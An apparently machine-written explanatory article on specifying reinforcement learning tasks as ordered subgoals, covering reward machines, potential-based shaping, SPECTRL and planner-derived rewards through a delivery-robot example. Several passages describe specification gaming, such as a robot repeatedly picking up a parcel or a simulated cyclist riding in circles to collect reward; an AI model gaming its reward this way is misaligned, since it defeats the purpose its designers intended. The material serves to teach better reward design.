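# Specifying tasks as sequences of subgoals instead of reward functions

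## What does it mean to specify a task by subgoals?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The reward is a number, and in most applications a person must write the rule that calculates it. People often write this rule badly, and the program then learns to do something nobody wanted. Specifying a task by subgoals is one proposed remedy. The user lists, in order, the conditions that should become true on the way to completing the task, and software turns the list into a reward.

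### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that learns is the agent, and whatever it cannot change at will belongs to its environment. Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The rule that assigns the number is the reward function. The agent's own rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

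G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late counts for about 37% of its face value.

Reinforcement learning assumes that anything we mean by a goal can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, calls this the reward hypothesis. In one of the chapter's examples, an office robot that collects empty soda cans gets +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. The −3 determines how much risk of a flat battery the robot should accept to collect more cans, though whoever chose that number may never have thought of it as a decision about risk.

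### One errand, written twice

Take a delivery robot on one floor of an office building. It must collect a parcel from the mail room, have it stamped at a desk, then leave it in a particular office. The state records where the robot and the parcel are and whether the parcel has a stamp. The actions are to move, pick up, put down, and present the parcel for stamping. A designer might write this reward:

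- +1 each time the robot picks up the parcel
- +1 when the parcel receives its stamp
- +10 when the stamped parcel lies in the office, which ends the run
- −0.1 for every step
- −5 for every collision

The +10 rewards the robot for completing the errand. The two smaller rewards give partial credit, because a robot that starts out moving at random will almost never complete the whole errand by luck and so would never learn that the +10 exists. *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2016) describes this problem in tasks that took four or five high-level actions and gave a reward only at the end. An agent that began with random behaviour essentially never found the reward. The step penalty discourages dawdling, and the collision penalty protects the staff.

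A robot that maximises this reward never leaves the mail room. Suppose the desk is 20 steps away, the office is 20 steps further on, and γ is 0.99. Counting from the first pick-up, the errand has a return of about 5, while endlessly picking the parcel up and putting it down again has a return of about 40. The designer can raise the final reward from 10 to 100, but this only works if the office is within about eighty steps of the mail room. The designer can instead reward only the first pick-up, but then the state needs an extra entry to record whether it has happened.

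Here is the same errand as a subgoal sequence:

1. The robot is holding the parcel.
2. The parcel bears a stamp.
3. The parcel is lying in the office.

A list of subgoals has no terms to weigh against each other, and a second pick-up makes no progress down the list. The entries are conditions on the world, so the robot is still free to find its own route. But the list leaves out two of the designer's concerns, collisions and speed, and a user who cares about either has to add it by some other means. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani, 2019) introduces SPECTRL, a language with a separate construct for constraints. In the paper's example, a robot must reach one place and then another, while "ensuring" throughout that it avoids an obstacle and has fuel left. The paper also lists questions that designers must answer when they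 set subgoal rewards by hand: how a finished subgoal should count against a broken constraint, what to do when there are several ways to reach a subgoal, and how to stop the agent from collecting the reward for the same subgoal twice, as in the mail-room example.

### Names for the errors

Reward misspecification is the broad term for cases where maximising the stated reward does not produce the behaviour the user wanted. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) defines it slightly differently, as a reward function that "does not fully capture the user's true objectives". The difference matters in practice because a reward can omit much of what the user cares about and still produce the right behaviour, as long as the omitted things never become relevant.

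Specification gaming, also often called reward hacking, is when an agent satisfies the letter of a specification but defeats its purpose, as the robot does when it picks up the same parcel all day. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter as a result.

Underspecification means leaving out a requirement, so that unwanted behaviour also satisfies the specification. Without the second subgoal, for example, a robot that walks straight past the desk would still satisfy the list. Overspecification is the opposite mistake of stating more than is needed to identify the intended behaviour.

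*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) defines these terms exactly. The definitions start from a model of what each action does and a target trace, which is the full record of states and actions the user hopes to see. An objective is correct for that trace if the trace is one of the optimal ways to fulfil it, and misspecified otherwise. A specification is underspecified if other traces would be optimal too. It is overspecified if it singles out the target trace but a smaller specification would too. This usage is narrower than the everyday one. In the paper's planning setting the shortest plan is the best, so a goal that omitted the stamp would count as misspecified, because the trip by way of the desk would no longer be optimal.

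By the same definitions, the three-line list above probably has one line too many. If the robot has to carry the parcel to get it stamped, "the robot is holding the parcel" adds nothing. The extra line is usually harmless, but if a colleague has the parcel stamped and drops it at the office herself, a robot following the list literally would pick it up and put it down again. Rani and colleagues consider the two faults very different, because an overspecified objective may rule out good solutions the user had not thought of, whereas an underspecified one can lead to unexpected behaviour or gaming.

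### Three jobs that subgoals do

The word "subgoal" is common in reinforcement learning, but most work that uses it is not about replacing the reward function. It helps to ask what happens in a given system when the robot skips the desk. Suppose the robot already has a reward function, but its author forgot the stamp and gave reward only for a parcel in the office.

Subgoals can be the whole objective. The user's list then replaces the faulty reward, and software derives a new reward from the list. If the desk is on the list, a robot that skips it has failed, because success means only completing the list. In SPECTRL, for example, Jothimurugan and colleagues define the learning problem as finding the policy most likely to produce a run that satisfies the specification.

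Subgoals can also serve as hints that speed up learning while the original reward stays in place. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people for an ordered series of subgoals in two navigation tasks and a robot pick-and-place task. They tracked progress with a score that rose with each subgoal reached and gave the agent extra reward equal to the (discounted) change in that score, a technique called potential-based shaping. Agents learned faster with these hints than with any of the alternatives tried, including randomly chosen subgoals. The technique is attractive because the extra reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, so it cannot harm a good reward. This also means it cannot repair a faulty reward like the delivery robot's. A hint about the desk may draw the robot there early in training, but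 the best policy under the faulty reward is still to go straight to the office, and a well-trained robot will do so.

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, subgoals are targets for separate policies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent as choosing which skill or subgoal to pursue now, whereas an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning chooses which basic action to take now. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave a standard formulation, in which an "option" is a policy with rules for where it may start and when it stops. In their example, a building of four rooms, each option learns to reach one hallway. It earns a subgoal value of +1 for stopping in the right hallway and 0 for ending up in the wrong one. They take the subgoals as given and leave open where these should come from.

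These little rewards train the parts. The agent is still trained to choose between the parts using the task reward, which also measures how well the whole task went, and it may lose none of that reward by leaving a subgoal unfinished. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) describes a small grid world in which every step has a reward of −1. An agent that finishes each subtask before choosing the next has an expected return of −12. The same agent gets −11 if it can reconsider its choice at every step, and −8 if it is also trained that way from the start. Dropping a subtask halfway can improve the return there because the subtasks are only a means of reaching a destination, but if a user needs the stamp, an agent that drops that subgoal halfway has failed.

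Real systems mix these roles. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) uses a planner to produce subgoals from an expert's simplified model of the task, trains a policy to reach them, and also uses the values in the simplified model to shape the reward. A list of subgoals replaces the reward function as the statement of what the user wants only when the list itself is the standard for success.

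*Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes an old objection to rewarding subgoals: a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may capture them and still lose the game. The chapter argues that the reward should convey what the user wants done, and the agent should work out how. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which the reward function mixes things people want for their own sake with things they want only as a means. Even a slight mixture leads to poor performance as measured by the true reward.

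The objection is sound, but it applies differently to the captured pieces and the stamp. Captures matter only as a means to winning, whereas the stamp is part of the order, and a parcel that arrives without it is the wrong result. So a subgoal belongs in the objective if the user would reject a finished job that lacked it. "The robot is holding the parcel" fails that test, though most people would write it first. A user who thinks in steps will tend to write down steps, and some of them will be only means to the result.

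### Where the idea comes from

Subgoals are older than reinforcement learning as a field. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*, Newell and Simon (1958) described a program that is given only a final goal and produces the subgoals itself, using means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that would reduce the difference. If that action is not yet possible, its preconditions become the next subgoal. For example, to get a parcel into an office you must carry it there, to carry it you must be holding it, and to pick it up you must first go to the mail room.

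Singh (1992) introduced the ordered list as a definition of the task in *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks*. His simulated robot moved about an 8 × 8 grid with three marked places, and his composite tasks combined elemental ones, such as "visit A" and "visit B", in a fixed order. The right move depended on which visits the robot had already made, so Singh added one memory bit to the state for each elemental task. The robot received 1.0 for finishing a composite task, lost 0.05 for every action, and got no reward for the stages in between. It also had to discover for itself how the task broke down into stages. Singh was studying how skills carry over from one task to another, and he did not present the list as a way for users to say what they want.

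Andreas and colleagues gave the learner a list of subgoals, which they called a policy sketch. A sketch is a sequence of names, such as "get wood" followed by the name of a crafting step. The agent trains one small policy for each name and reuses it wherever the name recurs. The names have no other meaning. Because nothing in the system detects whether "get wood" has happened, a sketch cannot be turned into a reward, as Jothimurugan and colleagues point out, and somebody still has to write the reward separately.

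*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machine, a small finite-state machine that advances when a detector registers an event in the world, such as the robot reaching the coffee machine. It gives reward according to how far it has advanced. A year later, SPECTRL let the user write a line of near-English instead of drawing the machine, which a compiler then built.

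### The claim to be tested

The case for subgoals depends on people being able to say what should happen, and in what order, more reliably than they can set numerical rewards. Jothimurugan and colleagues start from the premise that users often already have a sequence of high-level actions in mind. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, still describe getting people to specify rewards that lead to the outcomes they want as a key challenge. They also avoid hand-written numbers, but do so by learning the reward from preferences between behaviours.

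The claim is plausible, but for a long time nobody seems to have tested it. Rani and colleagues, who knew of no earlier comparison, formally hypothesized that people without AI training would give accurate goals more often than accurate rewards. The goals in their study describe only the end state and have no order, so even a clear result would apply to only part of the claim.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025) observes that users often write specifications that are logically correct but too coarse for an agent to learn from. Even a list that is both correct and learnable depends on detectors that recognise a stamp when there is one, and on the user having remembered to mention the stamp. If the mistakes people used to make in the reward weights reappear in the detectors or the list, the method has moved the problem without solving it.

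## How is a sequence of subgoals turned into a reward?

Two pieces of software between the robot and its learning algorithm turn the subgoals into a reward. A detector reports which subgoals hold at each step, and a small state machine tracks the robot's progress through the list and calculates the reward. Somebody still has to choose when to give reward, how much to give, and whether to add hints along the way. Some of these choices change which behaviour earns the most reward.

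### The detector and the machine

The detector, called the labelling function, takes the previous state, the action and the new state, and returns the set of facts that are now true. The delivery robot needs one fact for each line of its list: *holding*, *stamped* and *delivered*. Somebody has to build this detector, perhaps from a camera and a weight sensor, and everything below assumes its output is correct.

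The reports go to a reward machine with four states, u0 to u3. The machine starts in u0 and advances one state when the next fact on the list appears in a report; otherwise it stays in its current state. The run ends when the machine reaches u3. The table shows a run in which a robot fumbles the parcel once on the way, with the rewards it gets under two reward schemes.

| What the robot does | Facts reported | Machine state | Pay on completion | Pay at each stage |
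|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the mail room | none | u0 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the parcel | holding | u1 | 0 | 1 |
| Puts it down again | none | u1 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks it up again | holding | u1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has it stamped | holding, stamped | u2 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it in the office | stamped, delivered | u3 | 1 | 1 |

The robot gets no reward for the second pick-up under either scheme, because the machine advances from u1 only when the parcel is stamped. It also gets no reward for taking the unstamped parcel straight to the office. The machine stays in u1 and the run continues, so the robot can still go back to the desk.

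Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give the formal definition. Let P be the set of facts that the detector can report, S the environment's states and A the actions. A reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where

- U is a finite set of machine states and u₀ is the one it starts in;
- F is a finite set of terminal states, separate from U;
- δᵤ takes a machine state and a report (any subset of P) and returns the next machine state;
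- δᵣ takes a machine state and returns a reward function over S × A × S.

For the delivery robot, U is {u0, u1, u2} and F is {u3}. The robot needs only a *simple* reward machine, in which δᵣ takes the machine state and the report and returns a number. The general form is useful when part of the reward, such as a small penalty for motor force, depends on details that the facts leave out.

### Why the machine's state joins the robot's state

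Standard learning algorithms assume a Markov decision process, in which the current state and action are enough to determine the chances of each next state and reward. Giving a reward at each stage breaks this assumption. Suppose an unstamped parcel is lying in the mail room with the robot beside it. Picking up the parcel earns a reward of 1 if the robot has never touched it, but 0 if the robot has already picked it up and put it down. The environment's state and the robot's action are the same in both cases, but the reward is different.

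The machine's state does distinguish them: it is u0 in the first case and u1 in the second. So the solution is to let the robot's policy depend on the pair ⟨s, u⟩. While the machine is still running, the chance of moving from one pair to another is

p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise,

where L is the labelling function. The environment supplies all the randomness. Once s, a and s′ are fixed, so is the report, and the report together with u fixes the next machine state and the reward. Therefore the next pair and the reward depend only on the current pair and the action, which is what the Markov assumption requires. Any algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process keeps that guarantee here. Singh's memory bits did the same job.

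A larger problem is that, with three non-terminal machine states, the robot has three times as many situations to learn about. But the software has the machine's rules, so after each real step it can calculate what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every other machine state, and train on those imagined steps as well. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee-delivery example, an agent that wanders into the office before it has any coffee learns how to find the office, which it will need later. This method still converges to the best policy in problems small enough for a table of values, and in all of their experiments it learned faster than learning on pairs without the imagined steps.

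### Paying at the end or along the way

The effect of giving a reward of 1 on completion depends on the discount factor and on any other rewards. In *Symbolic Plans as High-Level Instructions for Reinforcement Learning*, Illanes, Yan and colleagues (2020) study tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal, and identify three safe combinations of rewards and discount factor. The first two assume that some policy is certain to reach the goal from every state.

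- Every step has a cost, there is no discounting and no bonus at the goal. The best policy reaches the goal at the lowest expected cost.
- The goal pays 1, nothing else pays, and γ is below 1. The best policy reaches the goal, and Illanes and colleagues add that it takes the fewest expected steps.
- The goal pays 1, nothing else pays, and there is no discounting. The best policy has the highest possible chance of reaching the goal, however long it takes.

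The claim about fewest expected steps is strictly true only when each action's outcome is certain. With γ = 0.9, a route that always takes 10 steps has a value of 0.35, while a route that is equally likely to take 1 step or 20 has a value of 0.51, even though it averages 10.5 steps.

Other combinations of rewards can keep the agent from finishing the task. If other positive rewards are available, the agent may collect them instead of finishing. If each step carries a penalty and future penalties are discounted, the agent may stand still. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties for standing still forever total only 10, so without a completion bonus the robot would stand still rather than take any route with an immediate penalty above 10. A user who writes a subgoal list doesn't have to choose these numbers, but whoever writes the conversion software has to get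 them right.

Rewarding the robot at each stage speeds up learning, but it can change which route is best. Suppose the building has a second stamping desk, 10 steps from the mail room and 35 from the office. The trip takes 40 steps by the old desk and 45 by the new one. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 only on delivery, the old desk gives the higher discounted return, 0.67 compared with 0.64. If the robot also receives 1 for the stamp, the new desk gives the higher return, 1.54 compared with 1.49, so the robot takes the longer trip to collect the stamp reward sooner.

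### Shaping by the number of subgoals done

Potential-based shaping, which Okudo and Yamada used for their hints, gives early feedback without this side effect. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, partly to explain well-known "bugs" in hand-made bonuses. Klassen (2016) quotes an example from Randløv and Alstrøm in lecture slides on that paper, which have the same title. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

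The remedy is to pay only for changes in a score Φ(x), called the potential of situation x. A loop then gains nothing, because whatever the agent earns on the way up it loses on the way down. With discounting, the new score needs a factor of γ for the cancellation to be exact. The extra reward for moving from x to x′ is

F(x, x′) = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x).

Over a run of T steps, the discounted total of the extra rewards is

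[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀).

The sum telescopes because each score in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last scores remain. If the score is 0 whenever a run ends, the total is −Φ(x₀), which is the same whatever the robot does.

For the delivery robot, let Φ be the number of subgoals done: 0 in u0, 1 in u1 and 2 in u2. Φ must be 0 in u3 because the run ends there. With γ = 0.99, the robot gets an extra 0.99 for the first pick-up and 0.98 for the stamp. It loses 0.01 for every step it spends in u1, 0.02 for every step in u2, and 2 on delivery. The discounted sum of these amounts over the whole errand is exactly 0.

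The robot loses 2 on delivery, which is more than the completion reward of 1. But it would also lose a discounted total of 2 if it stayed in u2 forever, at 0.02 per step. Delivering therefore leaves it better off by the full completion reward.

The same reasoning proves the general result. Let Q(x, a) be the best total the agent can expect after taking action a in situation x. Shaping changes this to Q(x, a) − Φ(x), subtracting the same amount for every action available in x, so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same. Klassen points out that shaping also subtracts Φ(x) from the value of any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* shows that, apart from rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

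Shaping matters only during learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one that has no shaping but starts with Φ added to its value estimates. The potential Φ therefore acts as a first guess at how good each situation is.

Software can calculate the potential from the reward machine alone. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small decision problem in which the agent can choose the next report freely, solve it, and use the negative of each state's value as its potential. In their coffee task, the agent must not step on any decoration, which would break it and end the run. Shaping gives a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for stepping on one, because all endings, including bad ones, must have the same potential. In theory this is harmless, because an agent that ends its run forgoes small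 rewards with the same total value. Shaping is guaranteed to preserve which policy is best, but not to help the agent find it faster. It helped ordinary Q-learning in two grid worlds, but made every method worse in a continuous world of moving balls.

### What a planner adds

So far the user has written every line of the list. A planner can write some of them. It needs a domain model, which describes the facts that can hold and what each action requires and changes. For the delivery robot, the model might be:

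- *Pick up* requires the parcel to be in the mail room, and makes *holding* true.
- *Stamp* requires *holding*, and makes *stamped* true.
- *Deliver* requires *holding*, makes *delivered* true and makes *holding* false.

The user now gives only the final goal, *stamped* and *delivered*, and the planner searches for actions that achieve it. The robot must be holding the parcel to stamp or deliver it, so it picks the parcel up first. It has to stamp the parcel before delivering it, because it no longer holds the parcel after delivery and can pick up parcels only in the mail room. The plan is therefore pick up, stamp, deliver, and the user never had to write "the robot is holding the parcel". But if the user forgets to ask for the stamp, the planner will leave out the trip to the desk.

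Illanes, Yan and colleagues, in *Leveraging Symbolic Planning Models in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, turn such a plan into a reward machine. Each action aᵢ in the plan [a₀, …, aₙ] comes with the set of observations α(aᵢ) that should accompany it. The machine has states u₀ to uₙ₊₁, and its rules are

- from uᵢ, move to uᵢ₊₁ if the report equals α(aᵢ), and otherwise stay;
- pay 1 for the move from uₙ to uₙ₊₁, and 0 for everything else.

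With three actions, this gives the same chain as before, u0 to u3. Their rule requires the report to match exactly, which works in their test world because each place produces a single observation. But the delivery robot's detector reports *holding* and *stamped* together at the desk, so its machine should check only that the report contains the expected fact.

A plan often orders actions more strictly than the task requires. If a robot has to bring both coffee and mail to an office, it must collect each before delivering it, but it can start with either. Illanes and colleagues therefore use a partial-order plan, which keeps only the necessary constraints. The machine then has one state for each set of actions the robot could have completed so far. In this example, nine states cover all six permissible orders.

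In the experiments, agents had already practised basic skills, such as getting coffee, and had to combine them for new tasks. After 10,000 training episodes in the office world, agents restricted to skills that advanced the partial-order plan found routes about 3 steps longer than the best known, compared with about 6 steps longer for agents that followed a single fixed plan and more than 12 for agents free to try any skill. In 6,936 of 8,000 trials in a continuous world with moving animals, the restricted agents found a shorter solution than unrestricted agents given the same reward.

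These gains are in learning speed, and they depend on a person having written an adequate model. The machine also makes the plan part of the objective, so a robot that reaches the final goal by a route outside the plan gets no reward. In their 2020 paper, Illanes and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the agent for reaching the final goal and using the plan only to limit which skills it may choose. These limits can rule out the best route, and a strict sequence can never do better than the partial-order plan made from it. On the hardest office task, partial-order guidance brought the agent to within about 10 steps of the optimum after 70,000 training steps, while plain Q-learning reached the optimum but needed 3,850,000.

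### From a planned path to a dense reward

A robot arm may need guidance between subgoals as well as at them. Potential-based shaping can provide it without changing the optimal policy, but *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that lack this guarantee. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) propose a compromise, final-volume-preserving shaping, which may change the agent's route but not where it ends up. The "final volume" is the smallest set of states in which an optimal agent is certain to be after some finite time.

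The method starts from a path p₀, p₁, …, p_{L−1} through the space of states, which a planner or a person draws up from a rough model. The last point lies in the target region B. At each step the agent receives

- 1 if the new state s′ is in B;
- ½ · (k + 1)/L · exp(−d² / 2σ²) otherwise.

Here k is the index of the path point nearest to s′, and d is the distance from s′ to that point. The fraction (k + 1)/L measures progress along the path, from nearly 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The exponential factor is 1 on the path and shrinks as the agent moves away from it, at a rate set by the width σ. The factor ½ keeps every reward along the way at or below half of the reward for reaching the target. On a path of 40 points, an agent exactly at the twentieth gets 0.25, and an agent one σ to the side of it gets about 0.15.

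An agent could collect these rewards for ever by staying near the end of the path, and the discount factor determines whether this gives a higher return than going on to the target. Suppose an agent can get Δ per step by staying where it is, or can walk for t steps without reward and then get 1 per step for ever in the target region. Staying is worth Δ/(1 − γ) and leaving is worth γᵗ/(1 − γ), so leaving is better when γᵗ exceeds Δ. With Δ = ½ and t = 40, this requires γ above about 0.983. Schubert and colleagues prove a general bound of this form, and a much lower γ is enough when the reward rises steadily along the agent's path. The calculation assumes that the target gives a reward at every step. If the run ended on arrival with a single reward of 1, staying would be worth almost 50 at γ = 0.99, and leaving would be worth less than 1.

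The guarantee covers only the target region, so in the delivery errand the robot could skip the stamping desk. A designer who wants the stamp has to define B as the states in which a *stamped* parcel is in the office.

Schubert and colleagues tested the method on a simulated arm that had to push a box across a table to within 0.1 units of a goal. The arm moved at random in 10% of the steps, and the path came from a noise-free model, so the arm could not simply follow it. They trained 40 agents with each type of reward. With the new shaping, some agents succeeded consistently after about 300 practice episodes. With potential-based shaping built from the same path, or with no shaping, none did after 1,500. Schubert and colleagues attribute this to the way potential-based rewards cancel out when the agent moves away from a good position, so that an unskilled agent passing through one learns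 little from it. *Learning to Execute* (Schubert, Driess and colleagues, 2021) extends the formula to many plans at once and trains a single policy that takes the plan as an input.

### Compiling a written specification

SPECTRL uses a compiler where Illanes and colleagues use a planner. The user has to supply the steps, but needs no domain model. A specification has four possible forms: *achieve* a condition, do one task *ensuring* a condition throughout, do one task and then another (written with a semicolon), or do one task *or* another. The delivery errand with a safety rule becomes

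(achieve holding; achieve stamped; achieve delivered) ensuring clear of people

For each basic condition, the user supplies a yes-or-no test and a number that measures how well the condition holds. The number must be positive exactly when the condition is true. For reaching a point, Jothimurugan and colleagues use 1 minus the distance to the point, and for avoiding an obstacle, they use the distance to the obstacle. When two conditions are combined, "and" takes the smaller of their numbers and "or" takes the larger. This method suits places better than stamps because a stamp is either there or not, so a user who wanted to guide the robot towards one would have to use the distance to the desk.

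The compiler then builds a task monitor, which is similar to a reward machine but also has registers that store real numbers. When the robot completes a subgoal, a register records how well it did. Other registers keep the worst value so far for each constraint. The reward for a finished run is the smallest number in the registers, so passing too close to an obstacle once can determine the reward for the whole run. The robot also chooses when to count a subgoal as done, and it may get a higher value by moving closer to the target's centre first.

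An unfinished run would score minus infinity, which teaches the robot nothing about how close it came. The compiler therefore gives unfinished runs partial credit:

R = max α + 2C(d − D) + C_min

Here α is the best value the robot achieved, in its last monitor state, on a measure of how close it came to leaving that state. C is an upper bound on the absolute value of α, d is the number of stages the run completed, D is the number in the full task, and C_min is below the score of any finished run. Because α lies between −C and C, spacing the stages 2C apart keeps their scores from overlapping. In a task with three steps in a fixed order, with C = 1 and C_min = 0, a robot that never gets the parcel scores between −7 and −5, one that stops after the pick-up scores between −5 and −3, one that stops after the stamp scores between −3 and −1, and one that finishes scores above 0.

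This formula preserves the ranking of runs, so if one run scores higher than another before shaping, it still does afterwards. In a deterministic environment, that is enough to preserve the best policy. When outcomes are random, the agent maximises its average score, which the ranking does not determine. For example, a policy that finishes half the time with a score of 0.5 and otherwise never finds the parcel, scoring −6, averages −2.75. A policy that always gets the stamp and never delivers might average −2, and the learner would prefer it even though it never completes the errand. Jothimurugan and colleagues claim the guarantee only for deterministic environments, but report that the shaping also works well in random ones.

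Their main tests used a simulated robot moving on a plane with some random noise and limited fuel. The seven tasks ranged from reaching one point while avoiding an obstacle to visiting five points in order. They compared SPECTRL with three alternatives:

- TLTL, which uses a similar numerical measure of a logical formula directly as the reward, without a monitor;
- CCE, the constrained cross-entropy method, a learning algorithm for tasks with constraints;
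- SPECTRL without the partial credit.

SPECTRL came close to a 100% success rate in every run on the first five tasks, and in four runs out of five on the two longest. TLTL did about as well on three of the shorter tasks, at least in some runs, though it learned two of them more slowly. CCE did worse when the task added a fuel limit to the obstacle. TLTL and CCE both did poorly on the three tasks that required memory, where the right move from a given point depended on which points the robot had already visited. Without partial credit, the robot learned only if it completed the task by chance.

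TLTL and CCE had no record of completed subgoals, so much of SPECTRL's advantage on the longer tasks probably comes from the monitor's memory, which any reward machine would also provide. The results show that agents can learn from the compiled rewards, but none of the comparisons included a hand-written reward for the same task, so it is unclear whether a careful engineer could have done as well without the language.

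### What happens to the best policy

Pairing the machine with the environment does not change which behaviour is best. The other conversions differ in this respect, and the table compares each with a reward given only when the robot completes the user's list, or reaches the final goal if the user gave only that.

| Conversion | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping, with the same potential at every ending | None |
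| Fixed reward at each stage | May favour reaching early stages sooner over finishing sooner |
| Reward machine made from a plan | Must follow the plan, even if a better route exists |
| Final-volume-preserving shaping | May change the route, but keeps the final region if γ is high enough |
| SPECTRL's partial credit | Guaranteed to be harmless only when actions have certain outcomes |
| Separate policy for each subgoal | May finish one subgoal in a bad position for the next |

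The last row describes a common shortcut, in which each stage has its own policy that earns a bonus for completing the stage as fast as possible. In the coffee task of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the policy for getting coffee always goes to the nearest coffee machine, even when another is on a shorter route to the office. They saw the same problem with a simulated running robot that had to go back and forth between two points. Separate policies ran at full speed to each point, overshot it, and managed about 6 laps, while a single policy trained on the whole reward machine learned to brake early and managed about 9.

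The ranking reversed when the robot had to run past a chain of markers to a distant point, with a large reward only at the end. The separate policies did best because each marker gave them something to learn from. Preserving the best policy doesn't help much if the agent never finds it. On the back-and-forth task, a standard algorithm given only the exact reward was still no better than random after training for 30 million steps, over three days.

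## Which tasks can be written as subgoals?

A subgoal list can replace a reward function only for tasks that a list can express. Tasks can also be specified with a reward that depends only on the present moment, a single final goal, or a temporal logic formula. Each of these four methods cannot express some tasks that another can.

### Tasks with no reward

Most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks have no such reward. They considered three definitions of a task:

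- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the highest return while every other policy has less;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning the runs of states and actions that policies produce. For example, a user might want the robot to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

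For each definition they found a task and an environment in which no Markov reward works. One of their examples follows the pattern of "one or the other but not both". Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms forever, and each room has a left and a right door. To spread the wear, the user wants it to use the left door in one room and the right door in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Let x be the reward for a door in the first room and y the reward for a door in the second. Up to a common factor, the returns of the four policies are

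- left, right (acceptable): x_L + γy_R
- right, left (acceptable): x_R + γy_L
- left, left (unacceptable): x_L + γy_L
- right, right (unacceptable): x_R + γy_R

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the returns of the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers the designer picks, the acceptable policies can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

The difficulty arises because the user accepts more than one policy. If the user wants only one policy, with a fixed action in each state, a reward function for it always exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a reward of 0 for the wanted action in each state and −1 for any other.

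Tasks that no reward function can express are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. Nearly every setting included some sets that no reward function could express. Reward functions could express a smaller share of the sets when the acceptable policies were less alike.

### Order needs memory

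As with the delivery errand, a reward that depends on order needs a reward machine or some other record of the past. In *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026), for example, an agent must reach an egg, a pickaxe and a door in that order while avoiding lava. The image it receives shows its current position but not where it has been. Memory also solves the two-door problem, because the robot can then get a reward of 1 whenever it uses the opposite side from last time.

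However, visiting places "in order" can mean several things. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of common instructions for robots, distinguishes three. A sequenced visit requires the robot to visit each place after visiting the previous one, but allows extra visits out of turn. An ordered visit forbids visiting a later place before an earlier one. A strict ordered visit also forbids visiting the earlier place twice before the later one.

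The delivery robot's machine enforces only the first of these, since it allows the robot to detour to the office with the unstamped parcel. If the user is worried that somebody will open the parcel during that detour, the list needs to prohibit the detour as well as specify the order of the subgoals.

A reward machine's memory is also finite. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) points out that reward machines can describe only regular languages, the patterns a device with a fixed number of states can recognise. A machine can check that five parcels went out and five receipts came back, but it can't check that the numbers match if the number of parcels has no limit. The paper replaces the machine with a more powerful monitor that can count.

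### One statement for many environments

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program that takes an environment as input and outputs a policy. A good program should work on every input, and the paper argues that reward functions often don't, because their numbers have to change when the environment changes.

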